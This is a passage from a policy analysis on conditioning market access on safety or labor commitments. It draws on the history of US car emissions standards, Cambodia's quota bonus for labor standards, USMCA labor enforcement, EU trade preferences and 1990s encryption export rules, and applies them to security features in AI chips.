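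Carmakers then adopted the catalytic converter more widely than the EPA had expected. The converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Ruckelshaus thought that most models sold outside California could meet the interim limits without one. But the share of new cars with a converter rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80 percent in 1975, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). One likely reason is that the converter let carmakers avoid the engine adjustments they had used until then, which hurt performance and fuel economy.

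Congress postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). By 1981, more than two thirds of new cars had a more advanced emission control system, usually the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides.

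The carmakers were therefore partly right about the deadline, but wrong to suggest that trying to meet it would ruin them. A report for the California Air Resources Board, which sets the state's car standards, found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total new car sales. The board has an interest in that conclusion, but the industry did survive. Even with the delays, the 1975 models achieved 83 percent of the final goal, according to an article in that year's Congressional Record.

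### Why a threat to close an industry is hard to believe

If the big carmakers had all failed to meet the 1975 standards, the EPA could in theory have stopped them from selling cars. The D.C. Circuit wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. Even Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, expected Congress to step in if a shutdown was near. The companies could predict this too. When carrying out a threat would hurt the public as much as the company, the company has a reason to arrive at the deadline unprepared and ask for relief.

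Carmakers invested a great deal, although this logic implies that they should have invested nothing. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, offers an explanation. The officials who enforce a standard want to please the congressional committee that wrote it, because they answer to that committee. A president may prefer to grant relief but be too weak or too busy to overrule the officials. So carmakers don't know whether the government will back down.

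In Kleit's model, a company can improve its product early at low cost or at the last minute at a higher one. Let p be the chance that the government enforces the standard, and m the number of times more that a given improvement costs at the last minute. If the standard is at the best level for society, the company makes this fraction of the ideal early improvement:

p(1 + m) / (1 + pm)

If late improvements cost twice as much (m = 2) and the probability of enforcement (p) is 0.5, the fraction is 75 percent. If p is only 0.2, it is still 43 percent. Companies can therefore have reason to do most of the work even when they doubt the threat, because early improvements are cheap insurance against enforcement.

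This relies on Kleit's assumption that the first steps cost very little. That may be true of tuning an engine, but not of a security feature that needs $200 million of design work before it does anything. A company that doubts the government's word may well spend nothing on such a feature.

A comparison with airbags suggests that credibility did matter. The government ordered carmakers to install airbags at about the same time as it ordered cleaner exhausts, but the airbag requirement didn't take effect for nearly 20 years. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that airbags were no harder or costlier to adopt than cleaner exhausts, and attribute the delay to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting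 the safety agency. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technologies as black boxes and overlooks how closely carmakers had to work with their suppliers. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggest that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that the government would enforce the law, while Ford and General Motors invested heavily. This account of their paper comes from a summary by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*.

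A promise of new exports has an advantage over this kind of threat. If a chip company doesn't build the required feature, the government only has to leave the existing restriction in place, which wouldn't close any factories.

### Holding back, or racing ahead

A company may also worry that if its research succeeds, the regulator will tighten the standard, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. A carmaker that finds a cheap way to cut emissions by 90 percent has shown the regulator that 95 percent might be affordable. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, models an industry that chooses its research jointly and faces a regulator who can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. The industry in this model invests too little, according to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*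 (Puller, 2006).

Puller's model adds competition between companies. The regulator announces a standard, companies do research that makes it cheaper to meet, and the regulator then adjusts the standard to suit what they have achieved. Each company still fears a tighter standard, but it can now gain from one that raises its rivals' costs by more than its own.

With the numbers Puller chose, a monopolist does no research unless the regulator can commit to the standard in advance. That commitment raises the public's benefit from 83 to 98 percent of what regulation could achieve. With two competing companies, the public gets 99 percent even without commitment, because if one company holds back, the other can innovate and leave the first facing a standard that is expensive to meet.

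The result weakens when companies can copy each other. If four fifths of what one company learns leaks to the other, neither does any research. Competition can also suffer, because a company may innovate heavily to bring in a standard that drives a rival with much higher costs out of the market. Puller warns that these results depend on the particular equations and numbers, and offers examples instead of a statistical test.

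The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and then supported an international phaseout that smaller producers were poorly prepared for. DuPont's interest largely coincided with the public's, unlike that of Unocal, an oil company that showed California's regulators a cheap way to make gasoline cleaner but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. A chip company with a patented method of location verification could profit in the same way from an export condition based on that method.

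Both effects may have been at work among carmakers in 1973. Ford and General Motors asked for a delay, but they also proposed California limits that they said would force every company to use catalysts there. Chrysler was much more reluctant. This fits Puller's model, although the two companies may simply have wanted a smaller first step than the one Congress had ordered.

Outside suppliers have less reason to hold back, since a tighter standard brings them more customers. Catalyst makers and other firms outside the car industry developed the core technology of the three-way converter, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But these firms depend on carmakers to buy what they invent. In the 1960s, independent companies developed four pollution-control devices for the California market, and carmakers used none of them. Many of the developers then left the field, complaining that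 the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment (Air & Waste Management Association, 2009).

### California's electric cars

In 1990 California went further and required zero-exhaust-emission cars to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state in 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. At the time this meant battery cars, which were expensive and had a short range.

A mandate to sell electric cars works only if people buy them, whereas a catalytic converter cleans the exhaust whether or not the driver cares about pollution. Wallace, in *Driving Technology*, criticizes California's officials for not distinguishing between forcing companies to develop a technology and forcing them to commercialize it. The state dropped the mandate's early targets in 1996 and weakened the later ones several times. General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, in 1996, but ended the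 program in the early 2000s and scrapped most of the cars.

California kept the mandate in place partly by letting companies trade credits. A company that sold more electric cars than required earned credits, which it could sell to companies that fell short. This let carmakers leave the work to whichever company could do it most cheaply, and let companies that specialized in electric cars earn money from credits as well as car sales. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, earned billions of dollars from credits under California's rules and similar ones elsewhere. The rule worked as a pull incentive for Tesla, funded by its competitors.

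Credits have value only while other companies need them. California later raised its target and planned to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, but it needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Congress took away the state's authority for the 2035 rule in 2025, after Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a regulation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need.

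In June 2026 the EPA tried to open four more waivers to repeal in the same way, including one from 2009. California sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a regulation. On September 2 federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the move while the case continues, after finding that California would probably win. The EPA had previously treated the waivers as orders, which Congress generally can't repeal under the act. Howell objected to the agency reclassifying them as rules, which Congress can repeal (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). California's separate challenge to the 2025 repeal was still pending in September.

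Companies that had built electric cars ahead of the rule stood to lose the most if it was cancelled. Suppose a company has 50,000 spare credits a year and expects to sell them for $2,000 each. If Congress cancels the rule, its competitors stop buying, and the company loses $100 million a year. It still has its factories and can still sell cars, but it built for a larger market than it now has. The competitors that invested too little save the $100 million. The D.C. Circuit had worried about the same injustice to Ford in 1973. Early investors don't always defend a rule, however. General Motors had invested heavily in electric cars by 2025, and it still lobbied for relief.

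### A car built to pass the test

To get permission to sell a model, a carmaker sends regulators test results from prototypes. Regulators later test some customers' cars. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed both kinds of test for years because their software could recognize a laboratory test, for example from the pattern of speeds and the lack of steering. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions when they measured exhaust during ordinary driving, and the EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015.

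Volkswagen's engineers responded to the standard by developing a way to pass the test without meeting it. Compliance would have made the cars more expensive or less pleasant to own, and buyers couldn't see the difference in the exhaust. The fraud eventually cost the company tens of billions of dollars in fines, repairs and buybacks, but the company presumably thought that nobody would catch it. The maker of an AI chip could similarly make a security feature behave differently under inspection, because it also writes the software that runs on the chip.

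The official progress on car pollution was real despite cheating on this scale. The Energy Institute at Haas' *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* (2022) attributes a 99 percent fall in emissions from US vehicles to exhaust standards. It draws on 65 million pollution readings, including some from roadside sensors that cheating software can't evade. Measuring cars in ordinary use therefore helps in judging the whole policy as well as in catching cheats.

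### How far standards spread

A strict standard in a large market can change products sold elsewhere. A company may find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. A company that has paid to meet the standard may also want other governments to impose the same costs on its local competitors. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect.

The evidence for it within the United States is good. Other states adopted California's 1990 low-emission program, as the National Academies' *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards* notes. Later in the decade, carmakers agreed to meet limits based on California's, although federal law didn't yet require them to. In return, the EPA offered stable rules and brought federal and California standards closer together, according to Lee and colleagues. The companies evidently valued predictability enough to make cleaner cars than federal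 law required. But California's standards had an unusual legal advantage, since other states could copy them but couldn't write their own.

The consulting firm MJBA (2018) credits California with policies and technologies that were later adopted around the world. The catalytic converter spread slowly, however. The National Research Council observes that Europe has tended to require new emission controls only after they have succeeded in the US market. Europe did not in effect require catalysts on all new gasoline cars until the early 1990s. For more than a decade, European carmakers fitted catalysts to cars for America while selling cars without them at home. This suggests that converters spread abroad more because American drivers' experience with them persuaded foreign governments than because foreign companies wanted access to the American market. Converters also needed unleaded gasoline,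 which a carmaker couldn't supply by itself.

Carmakers had made separate versions for California and for the rest of the country. They could do this because a catalytic converter is a separate part, and leaving it out saves money on every car. A security feature built into an AI chip's circuits would be more likely to spread to chips sold elsewhere, since designing a second chip without it is expensive. But if the feature is only firmware, the company can leave it off for other customers at almost no cost.

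## Trade deals: import quotas and tariff cuts in return for labor standards

Trade deals can offer a country better market access if its factories treat their workers well. Such a deal is harder to arrange than a car emissions standard, because the reward goes to a government, which then has to get hundreds of private companies to change. The best-documented attempt is a clothing agreement that the United States and Cambodia signed in January 1999.

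### Cambodia's quota bonus

For about 40 years, until the end of 2004, rich countries used quotas to limit how much clothing they imported from each poorer country. Cambodia came to the industry late and faced no quotas. Its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998, and American clothing makers asked their government to limit them. That same year, American labor groups complained about conditions in Cambodia's factories. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski 2005) describes how negotiators dealt with both complaints in one agreement. Polaski led the American side in some of the later talks, so this is partly an insider's account.

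Under the *Cambodia Bilateral Textile Agreement* (1999), Cambodia accepted limits on its exports to the United States in its twelve largest categories of clothing. The United States would decide by December 1 each year whether the factories "substantially comply" with Cambodian labor law and international labor standards. If they did, the limits would rise by 14 percent the following year, on top of their normal growth. The two governments would meet at least twice a year to discuss specific goals, and the United States could withdraw the bonus if conditions got much worse.

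The agreement's text offered an all-or-nothing bonus of 14 percent, but in practice the United States gave smaller bonuses for partial progress. When the two governments extended the agreement to 2004, they raised the maximum to 18 percent, according to a statement from the US trade representative's office, *U.S.-Cambodian Textile Agreement Links Increasing Trade with Improving Workers' Rights* (2002).

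| Year | Maximum bonus | Bonus granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14% | 9% |
| 2001 | 14% | 9% |
| 2002 | 18% | 9% |
| 2003 | 18% | 12% |
| 2004 | 18% | 18% |

Polaski argues that this worked better than earlier American trade programs, which granted access first and threatened to take it away later. Cambodia had to show progress before each reward, and it could earn another one the next year. The United States withheld the maximum reward for 2002 because of concerns about union rights and weak enforcement of labor law, an American diplomat told The Cambodia Daily (*US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*).

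However, the system tied bonuses to labor conditions less closely at its start and end. Inspections started late, so the United States granted the bonuses for 2000 and 2001 without any inspection results. The last four points of the 2004 bonus came in January 2005, after the quotas had ended. Ken Loo, secretary-general of Cambodia's garment manufacturers' association, wrote in a letter to a newspaper that Cambodia had asked for these points and that they applied only to the 2004 limits. By then, they could no longer change how any factory behaved in 2004.

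### How a national reward reached individual factories

The United States needed to know about conditions inside the factories, but neither government trusted Cambodia's own inspectors. The average civil servant earned $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in a garment factory, and inspectors commonly took bribes. The governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, which had never inspected private workplaces. It hired eight Cambodian monitors at good local salaries, which gave them a reason to refuse bribes, and had them check each factory against a list of 156 items. The first three years cost $1.4 million, or about $2,333 per factory a year. The US government paid $1 million, and Cambodia's government and its manufacturers split the rest. The foreign clothing brands that benefited from the inspections paid nothing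 directly.

The bonus gave an individual factory very little reason to improve, because a factory could share in the bonus whether or not it treated its own workers better. Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million in extra exports, or about $280,000 for each of roughly 200 factories. If a tenth of that was profit (an invented figure), the average factory gained $28,000 a year from the bonus. If a factory's own improvements raised the country's chance of a bonus by one percentage point, the factory's expected gain from making them was $280.

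At first, factories could refuse inspection and still benefit from the American quotas. In 2001, the Cambodian government began letting only inspected factories export under the quotas, and every factory then took part. However, a factory could still let the inspectors in, ignore their advice and keep its share of the quotas.

The ILO dealt with this partly by publishing factories' names. Its first report on a group of factories gave only combined results. The monitors then went back, and the next report named each factory and listed what it had and hadn't fixed. Foreign brands used the reports to choose suppliers. Nike had left Cambodia after the BBC interviewed two apparently underage workers at one of its suppliers, and it came back after the ILO's first report.

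Polaski's figures for 121 factories that the ILO inspected twice show how unevenly they responded:

| Area | No problems at first | Fixed all | Fixed some | Fixed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom of association | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Nearly every factory did something about wages and safety. But of the 100 factories with problems over working hours, 43 fixed none of them, perhaps because less overtime can mean fewer orders. The United States still gave Cambodia the full bonus for 2004. A government that wants its trade policy to succeed may be lenient when it judges whether the other side has earned its reward.

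It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Polaski has no comparison group of similar factories that couldn't earn it, and the brands' demands may have mattered as much. Polaski thinks they did in some cases, noting that exports of clothing outside the quotas rose from $83 million in 1999 to $334 million in 2002, while exports under the quotas rose only from $433 million to $627 million. Since the bonus did nothing for clothing outside the quotas, Polaski concludes that good labor standards were attracting buyers. A simpler explanation is that the quotas limited exports of the clothing they covered, and factories switched to products without quotas.

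### After the bonus disappeared

The worldwide quota system ended on January 1, 2005. Cambodia's factories and their competitors in other countries could then sell as much clothing as they liked to the United States. If the bonus alone had kept labor standards up, those standards should have fallen.

Working conditions in Cambodia's factories did not decline after the quotas ended, at least for some years. *Lights On* (Robertson 2019) cites a 2009 study by Melanie Beresford that found no decline in response to the tougher competition. In Robertson's own data, average compliance rose until 2010, though more slowly after 2006, and fell between 2011 and 2017. Cambodia and its manufacturers had asked the ILO to stay, and the government still required factories to accept inspection before they could export. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), summarizing the journal version of Polaski's paper, also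 reports that labor conditions and exports kept improving after the quotas ended.

Factories may also have kept their improvements because they had already paid for them. A factory that has installed better ventilation saves little by removing it. Getting the factory to make the investment in the first place is harder. Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, studied 1,154 inspections and found that factories were about 7.5 percentage points less likely to start meeting a requirement if this took a large investment they couldn't reverse. For an AI chip company, designing a security feature is a much larger investment of this kind.

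The ILO program, by then called Better Factories Cambodia, stopped naming factories in November 2006. While it was naming them, average compliance rose from 82.5 percent at a first visit to 84.8 percent at a second. Afterwards, it rose only from 88.3 to 88.4 percent between the two visits. Factories that didn't supply a brand with a reputation to protect got worse on average, though they did not fall back to their starting level. Ang and colleagues conclude that the threat of publicity had kept these factories from free-riding on the others' reputation. This is plausible, but factories in the later period also started with higher compliance and had less left to fix, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of naming.

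The program resumed naming factories in 2014, over the manufacturers' objections. Loo warned that naming them could do more harm than good, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Labour monitor to name factories*. The program began publishing every factory's results on 21 critical issues, such as locked emergency exits and unpaid bonuses. It also listed the worst factories, those more than two standard deviations below average on a wider set of 52 issues.

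Robertson compared how compliance changed on the 21 published issues and on other issues in the same factories. Compliance on the published issues improved relative to the rest, and by the program's own figures, the share of factories that met all 21 rose from 30 to 46 percent. But the listed factories did worse after the change, relative to the others. Many were small and struggling, and Robertson suggests they may have needed money and customers more than publicity.

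The gain on the 21 issues may also be smaller than it looks. If a factory moved a safety manager from an unpublished problem to a published one, results would improve on the published problem and worsen on the other, and Robertson's method would count both changes as a benefit of publicity. Robertson accepts that the results are consistent with such shifts. An agency that published security scores for AI chips should expect companies to work on what the scores cover and neglect the rest.

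Some factories also prepared for inspections that were supposed to be a surprise. A worker told Human Rights Watch that before a visit in 2014, managers gave workers two hours' notice, told them not to speak to the visitors, and warned that if they did, the factory would lose business and they would lose their jobs. Volkswagen's software similarly turned on the pollution controls during a test.

### Did the deals choose countries that were already improving?

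Labor clauses are hard to evaluate because governments choose their trade partners. If the United States signs deals only with countries that already protect workers, those countries will have better labor standards than the rest even if the deals achieve nothing. Studies can also underestimate a deal's effect, because a government that badly wants a deal may improve its labor laws before signing. A study that measures changes only from signing onward will miss those improvements.

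Moonhawk Kim looked for this early effect in *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), using data on American trade partners from 1982 to 2005 to test whether countries strengthened labor protection before they negotiated or signed a deal. They were significantly more likely to do so, according to Poliscidata's *How Trade Partners Boost Labor Rights to Court U.S. Trade Deals*. The pattern was especially clear before the Trade Act of 2002, in which Congress showed a stronger interest in labor standards. Kim's explanation is that governments strengthened protection in advance to make themselves more attractive partners.

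If Kim is right, the prospect of market access can improve labor standards more than the conditions in the final agreement do. This would make sense, because a country has the most to gain from improving its standards while the United States can still refuse to sign. After signing, the United States has to disrupt existing trade to punish violations, and it may not want to.

But the order of events doesn't prove that the prospect of a deal caused the improvement. A reforming government might strengthen its labor laws and seek trade deals as parts of the same program, without doing either for the sake of the other. American negotiators might also approach improving countries first. In both cases the improvement would come before the deal, as Kim found. If countries that wanted a deal and didn't get one improved their labor laws while they had hopes of a deal and then let them weaken, that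 would be good evidence that the prospect mattered.

This objection applies less to Cambodia. The United States started negotiating because Cambodian exports were growing fast and labor groups were already complaining about the factories, not because Cambodia had a good record. Selection is a greater danger for chips, because a company that has almost finished a security feature has the most reason to accept a promise of wider exports.

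A deal's terms still seem to matter. Miravet and Martinez (2026) find that the effects of labor clauses depend on how enforceable and broad they are, but also stress that such clauses are limited in how far they can get countries to obey labor law.

### Penalties for a single workplace

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, targets individual factories much more directly. Under its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, anyone can complain to the US government that a workplace in Mexico is denying workers the right to organize and bargain collectively. US officials then have 30 days to look into it. If they find the complaint credible, they can ask Mexico to review the case, and the two governments often agree on a plan to fix the problem. If the governments disagree, a panel of labor experts may investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA*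 (2026), the United States can eventually impose tariffs or penalties on the factory's goods, or block the goods of repeat offenders.

This removes the problem that Cambodia had with its national bonus, because only the factory that breaks the rules loses access. The main weakness is that enforcement depends on a complaint. If workers are too frightened to make one, or don't know that they can, the factory keeps its access without any inspection. The mechanism also covers only union rights, so it can't directly address dangerous machinery, and it excludes agriculture.

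The United States had used the mechanism in about 40 cases by August 2026, six of which went to a panel. Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025) counts only six cases in the first two years, 2021 and 2022, then 25 over the next two, and another six between January and August 2025. If the total of about 40 is roughly right, the United States has brought few new cases since August 2025. Mexico has never used the mechanism against an American workplace, and it could do so only where US labor authorities had already issued an order.

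Some cases moved quickly. The United States asked for a review of Volkswagen's plant in Puebla in May 2024 and announced a resolution that August, according to a list kept by the U.S. Department of Labor. One of the first cases, at General Motors' plant in Silao, led to a vote on the union contract and then to a new union election. Other cases took much longer. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a joint plan for four workplaces that the governments announced in February 2026. Unions had filed the earliest of the petitions behind it in October 2024.

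Another risk is that workers who fear a complaint might cost them their jobs will be slower to make one. The United States brought two cases over a car parts plant in Piedras Negras, and agreed on a second set of remedies with Mexico in March 2023. By October the plant had closed, though the department's list doesn't give the reason.

The United Steelworkers, an American union, accepts that there has been progress but says that Mexican factory workers still earn only 10 percent of American manufacturing wages, and that the gap hasn't narrowed. Forty cases could hardly be expected to narrow it in a country with many thousands of factories. A fairer test is whether the cases scared other employers into behaving better. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* quotes Benjamin Davis, the union's international affairs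 director, as saying there was "probably a demonstration effect", but nobody seems to have measured it.

Market access under the agreement has become less certain, which can discourage investment. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the agreement for another 16 years in its current form. It stays in force until 2036, and the three countries will review it every year unless they agree to renew it.

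### When Europe took preferences away

Cambodia later lost part of its access to the European Union market for breaking the conditions. As one of the world's poorest countries, it could sell everything except weapons to the EU without tariffs or quotas, provided that it respected basic human and labor rights. In 2017 Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party. The European Commission opened a formal procedure in February 2019 and decided a year later to withdraw some of the trade preferences. From August 2020, importers had to pay normal tariffs on some Cambodian clothing and shoes and on all Cambodian travel goods and sugar. The affected goods made up about a fifth of the country's exports to the EU, or roughly €1 billion a year.

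The tariff penalty didn't achieve its main political aim. Cambodia's government still barred the largest remaining opposition party from the 2023 election. The government had far more to lose from a free election than from tariffs on handbags, so the penalty would have had to be very large to change its decision.

The penalty also fell on the wrong people. A clothing factory that needs market access can pay its workers properly, but it can't legalize an opposition party. The quota bonus had depended on things that factories and labor officials could deliver within a year. The equivalent for an AI company would be losing its export permission because the government of the buyer's country had behaved badly. This might be justified on security grounds, but it would give the company no reason to build a safer product.

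The EU left about four fifths of the trade untouched, partly because a full withdrawal would have hurt hundreds of thousands of garment workers, most of them women. Carmakers had similar protection in 1973 because nobody believed the US government would close their factories.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using trade in a similar way to get countries to regulate AI. Governments would set up an international AI organization, which would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI. It would then examine each country and certify those whose laws meet the standards and whose regulators enforce them. The countries' own regulators would continue to supervise the companies.

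Participating countries would ban imports of goods made partly with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other things AI developers need. The risk of losing customers and chips would give countries a reason to regulate their AI companies. The EU's AI Act also sets conditions for access to a large market, but it applies them to companies and their products, not to whole countries.

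The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well countries oversee air safety. The United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose oversight it judges inadequate. Governments might accept certification of countries more easily than certification of companies, because foreign inspectors would have less need to enter private laboratories and see valuable secrets.

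The import ban would be hard to enforce, however. A customs officer can count shirts and usually find out where they came from, but a car looks the same whether its engineers used a certified AI system, an uncertified one, or none. Importers would have to rely on records from their suppliers, who would know which answer would get the goods admitted. People can also use an AI service over the internet, or download a model and run it at home, without any goods crossing a border.

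World trade rules could be another obstacle because they generally forbid a country to treat the same product differently depending on which member country it comes from. There are exceptions, including one for national security, but governments would probably argue for years about whether those exceptions cover a laptop designed with noncompliant software.

The threat would also be weakest against the countries that matter most. If a small country refused to regulate AI, others could stop buying from it at little cost. If the United States or China refused, a ban could cover a large share of everything the other countries import. Those countries would face great pressure to limit the ban, as the EU did with Cambodia, or to certify a country that didn't deserve it. The United States and China could expect this, so they would have less reason to change their laws.

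A national certificate creates the same problem as a national quota bonus. Every AI company in a certified country can export, including one that cuts corners on safety, unless its own regulator stops it. In Cambodia, the ILO's monitors went into each factory and reported what they found, but Trager and colleagues would have the international body judge the regulators. A country with good laws and timid inspectors might therefore keep its certificate until something went badly wrong. The standards would also cover only civilian AI, so a government could build dangerous systems for its armed forces and remain certified.

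## Encryption exports in the 1990s: licenses in return for built-in key recovery

In late 1996, the US government offered to let American technology companies export stronger encryption right away if they promised to develop key recovery, a feature that would let police with legal authority read encrypted data. Cambodia, by contrast, was supposed to show progress in its factories before the United States raised its quotas. Most of the technology companies hadn't built key recovery yet, which makes the offer one of the closest precedents for promising chip companies wider exports. Less than three years later, the government dropped the condition and announced that it would free nearly all encryption exports.

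### Keys and spare keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). An attacker can try every possible string until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. A Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 computers (Denning, 1997, *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*). At that rate, 100 billion keys an hour, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 82 years. But computers were improving fast, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

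Key recovery lets someone other than the user unlock encrypted data. In one common design, the program stores with the file a copy of the key that only the user's employer or a trusted third party can open. If the user loses the key, or the police have a court order, the employer or third party can use that copy to unlock the file.

Many businesses wanted key recovery for stored files, because an employee might die or quit without handing over the only key to a customer list. They had much less use for it in phone calls and messages, since both parties already have access to the contents. The FBI wanted it for both stored files and communications so that it could keep wiretapping criminals. Key recovery was therefore a safety feature mainly from the government's point of view, since for many users it added another way for someone else to get at their data.

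### The offer of 1996

The Clinton administration's first attempt, in 1993, was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for which two government agencies would hold the spare keys. Industry objected strongly. By 1996 the administration was willing to let private companies hold the keys, and in some cases the customers themselves.

The government did not limit encryption inside the United States, but companies disliked making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so export rules also affected what they sold at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration was relying on this effect. Companies could generally export only 40-bit products without special approval, and they badly wanted to sell stronger ones abroad.

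Vice President Al Gore announced the new offer on October 1, 1996. Under it, a company that had finished a product with key recovery could export it with keys of any length after a single review. A company that hadn't could export 56-bit products for up to two years, if it submitted a plan for developing and marketing key recovery. It had to renew its permission every six months by meeting milestones in the plan. After the two years, it could no longer export 56-bit products without key recovery.

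The Commerce Department gave Congress early results in 1997, seven months into the policy. Thirty-three companies had submitted plans, and the department had approved 29 and rejected none. It had also received more than 1,000 license applications for encryption exports worth over $500 million. The department took these numbers as proof that the policy was working. They showed that companies wanted to export encryption, which nobody had doubted. But a plan takes little effort to write, and since the department hadn't rejected any, its approval was weak evidence that a company meant to carry out its plan.

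### What companies built

Some companies built key recovery. Denning reports that by the end of January 1997, Trusted Information Systems (TIS), Digital Equipment Corporation and Cylink had general licenses to export strong encryption. TIS got its licenses within about a month of the new rules, so it must have done most of the work before it knew the rules' terms. Washington Technology (1997) lists IBM and Hewlett-Packard among the companies that had developed related products by that June, while Netscape had only promised to. Microsoft was about to ask for permission to export without guaranteeing all the features the government wanted.

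An alliance to develop key recovery grew from 11 companies in October 1996 to 48 by the end of January 1997. Denning expected other companies to follow the first three, and thought some might sell a single product line with key recovery at home and abroad.

Sales of products with key recovery are harder to establish, and neither Denning nor the Congressional Research Service gives figures for them. The whole American encryption market was worth only about $300 million in 1997, including $90 million in government purchases. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure, which suggests that the products were not selling well. That March, more than 100 companies and organizations, including some members of the key recovery alliance, formed a coalition to lobby against export controls and mandatory key recovery. Companies probably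 sold some key recovery for stored files, where customers had their own reasons to want it, and very little for communications.

### The retreat

In September 1998, three and a half months before the two years ran out, Gore announced that companies could keep exporting 56-bit products without committing to key recovery. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, companies no longer had to submit plans or renew existing ones. A year later the administration announced that it would free exports of encryption of almost any strength, and it issued the rules in January 2000.

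| Rules from | Exports allowed without key recovery | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 40 bits, with exceptions such as banking | Get approval for each stronger product it sold |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, for two years | Pass one review, submit a plan and meet its milestones |
| December 1998 | 56 bits almost everywhere, and any length for some buyers, such as American companies' foreign subsidiaries | Pass one review |
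| January 2000 | Any length for most buyers outside seven countries that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism | Pass one review and report some sales |

The 1998 terms also gave favorable treatment to "recoverable" products, a much looser category than key recovery. A product could qualify if it let a network administrator give police the unscrambled data, even if nobody held a spare key. Many business networks already worked this way. The Commerce Department then described industry's promotion of recoverable technologies as a success, although the government had partly redefined its condition to fit what companies already sold.

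By 2000, a company that had spent nothing on key recovery had much the same access to foreign markets as TIS. The D.C. Circuit had feared the same outcome for Ford if the government relaxed the 1975 car standards for General Motors. Companies that had doubted the restriction would last were right, and those that had expected it to last had spent money on a feature they no longer needed for exports.

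### Foreign rivals and reluctant customers

American companies argued that foreign customers would buy encryption from somebody else. In 1997, TIS counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries, compared with 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) found that development was spreading to more countries, and counted over 800 products, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Foreigners could also upgrade American software with a plug-in called SafePassage, which let a Netscape browser with 40-bit encryption connect to websites with 128-bit encryption. In 1998 the American company Network Associates had a Swiss company write its own version of the encryption program PGP from a printed book, because export controls didn't cover books.

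Nobody knew how much business American companies were losing. Denning cites an estimate by a group of computer company chief executives that $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue could be at stake by 2000. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, suggested only a minimum of a few million dollars a year. The Commerce Department thought American products still dominated the market and were generally better. But it conceded that few customers checked the quality of encryption before buying, so better quality may not have protected American sales.

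The companies' argument prevailed anyway. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the dispute or followed it closely, and concluded that the policy ended mainly because of the fear of losing foreign markets. Stewart Baker, the former top lawyer at the National Security Agency, told them that nobody had looked at this fear very closely. He thought foreign customers might have accepted key recovery if their own countries had held the keys, under the control of their courts.

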